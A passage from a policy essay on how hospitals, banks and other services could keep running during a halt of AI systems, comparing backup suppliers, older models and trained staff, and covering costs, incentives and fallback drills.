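Imagine a hospital where AI sorts 6,000 test results and alarms a day and picks out those that need a doctor's attention. The hospital could prepare for a halt by signing up a second AI supplier, by keeping an older model available, or by training staff to do the sorting themselves. How well each works depends on what has stopped:

| What has happened | Second AI supplier | Older model | Trained staff |
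| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model withdrawn for a fault of its own | Works | Works if it lacks the fault | Can handle urgent cases |
| Leading models found to share a fault | Probably fails | Works if it predates the fault | Can handle urgent cases |
| All advanced models halted | Fails | Works if the order exempts simpler models | Can handle urgent cases |
| Whole data centers shut down | Fails | Works only on the hospital's own computers | Can handle urgent cases |

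The second supplier is the best fallback for a product-level halt because it can take over nearly all the work. It is also cheap to keep ready, since AI companies mostly charge by use. But the hospital has to connect and test the second model in advance, or it could face months of work like the Pentagon's.

An older model does the job less well, and the hospital might need a copy on its own machines because AI companies eventually retire the old models they host. Whether the hospital could keep using that copy during a wider halt depends on how precisely governments can target the order. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, discuss plans that would either shut off AI chips or let them run only approved work. They rate data center controls as ready to use, but say controls built into chips or software lack even working prototypes.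 In an emergency, then, a government might have to stop much more than the dangerous models.

Trained staff are the only fallback in the table that works in every row, but they can handle much less work. Suppose one person can check 40 results an hour and the hospital can spare 45 hours of staff time a day. Staff can then check 1,800 results a day, or 30 percent of the total. If 1,500 results are urgent, and ordinary software can find them using fixed limits, such as a dangerously high potassium level, staff can check every urgent result and 300 others.

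This is why a minimum service can matter so much in deciding whether to halt a technology. In the earlier example, the service was worth $100 million a day and its expected harm was $40 million a day. If that service were an AI used by hospitals across a country, and staff checked a random 30 percent of results during a halt, the halt would cost $70 million a day and would not be worthwhile. If the same staff, working the same hours, checked a 30 percent that held 80 percent of the value, the cost would fall to $20 million a day and the halt would be worthwhile.

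In May 2021, Ireland's health service switched off all its computer systems to contain a ransomware attack and had to use paper instead. Hospitals kept treating emergencies but cancelled many outpatient appointments, and full recovery took about four months. The attack didn't involve AI, and staff were mostly returning to methods they remembered. Still, the experience suggests that a manual fallback can protect urgent care for weeks while postponed work piles up.

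### Who would pay for a fallback

Keeping people and equipment in reserve costs money every year, for a halt that may never come. If a payment service is worth $10 million a day, a fallback that preserves half of it would save $150 million in a 30-day halt. If the fallback costs $3 million a year, it is worth having when the chance of such a halt is above 2 percent a year. But if the bank that runs the service bears only a tenth of the losses, the fallback would save the bank $15 million, so the bank would want it only if the chance were above 20 percent a year.

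In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that if AI accidents become common, companies and countries should compete on their gains from AI minus the damage. Those that adopt it later but withstand accidents better could overtake the early leaders. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, but companies do have an incentive to keep their services running when AI fails. A bank that could still process payments when its rivals could not would win customers, as Reckitt did when Abbott's formula plant closed. The argument is strongest for frequent, moderate failures and much weaker for a rare technology-wide halt, which managers can easily dismiss as somebody else's problem.

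Companies also have a reason to stay unprepared, because after a disaster officials tend to exempt those who could not cope without the halted product, as the FDA did for babies who needed special formula. A company with a good fallback may lose its AI on the first day, while a competitor without a fallback is allowed to continue. AI suppliers benefit too, because a halt of their product is less likely when customers cannot switch. Regulators could counter this incentive by making companies that depend on AI without a fallback pay for the risk they create, much as large banks have to hold more capital.

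Timing also affects the cost. Pendleton and colleagues argue that the current boom in AI investment can cover the cost of making systems more resilient. Preparing people is probably cheaper now than it will be later. A hospital can pay staff who know the manual method to practice while it still employs them. Once it has let them go, it has to hire and train replacements.

### Drills and plans that fail

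Skills fade without practice, so a written fallback plan may depend on skills that nobody has any more. *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, an opinion column in HSToday, says AI should add to traditional controls rather than replace them, with an operator who can take over. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that organizations should test whether people can take over. Its example is a hospital whose AI triage tools go offline after clinicians have lost the habit of working without them.

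One way to keep a fallback tested is to use it all the time. Form3, a payments company on the British list, runs its services on several clouds at once, according to Wraight. Its daily operations therefore show that each cloud can carry payments, though this would not protect against faults in Form3's own software. A hospital could similarly have staff sort one result in twenty by hand. It would give up about 5 percent of the labor that AI saves, but it would keep some staff in practice and continuously check for the AI's mistakes.

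Regular use on a small scale still doesn't show whether staff could cope with a full halt. To find out, an organization has to switch the AI off long enough for tiredness and backlogs to appear, and record how much of the service staff deliver without it. If hospitals and banks reported those results to regulators, officials would have a measurement of s from before the disaster, instead of relying on warnings from companies that want to keep their AI. The results could still be too optimistic. Hospital managers will want to hold the drill on a quiet day with extra staff, to avoid the risk of harming patients, but a real halt might come during a flu epidemic.
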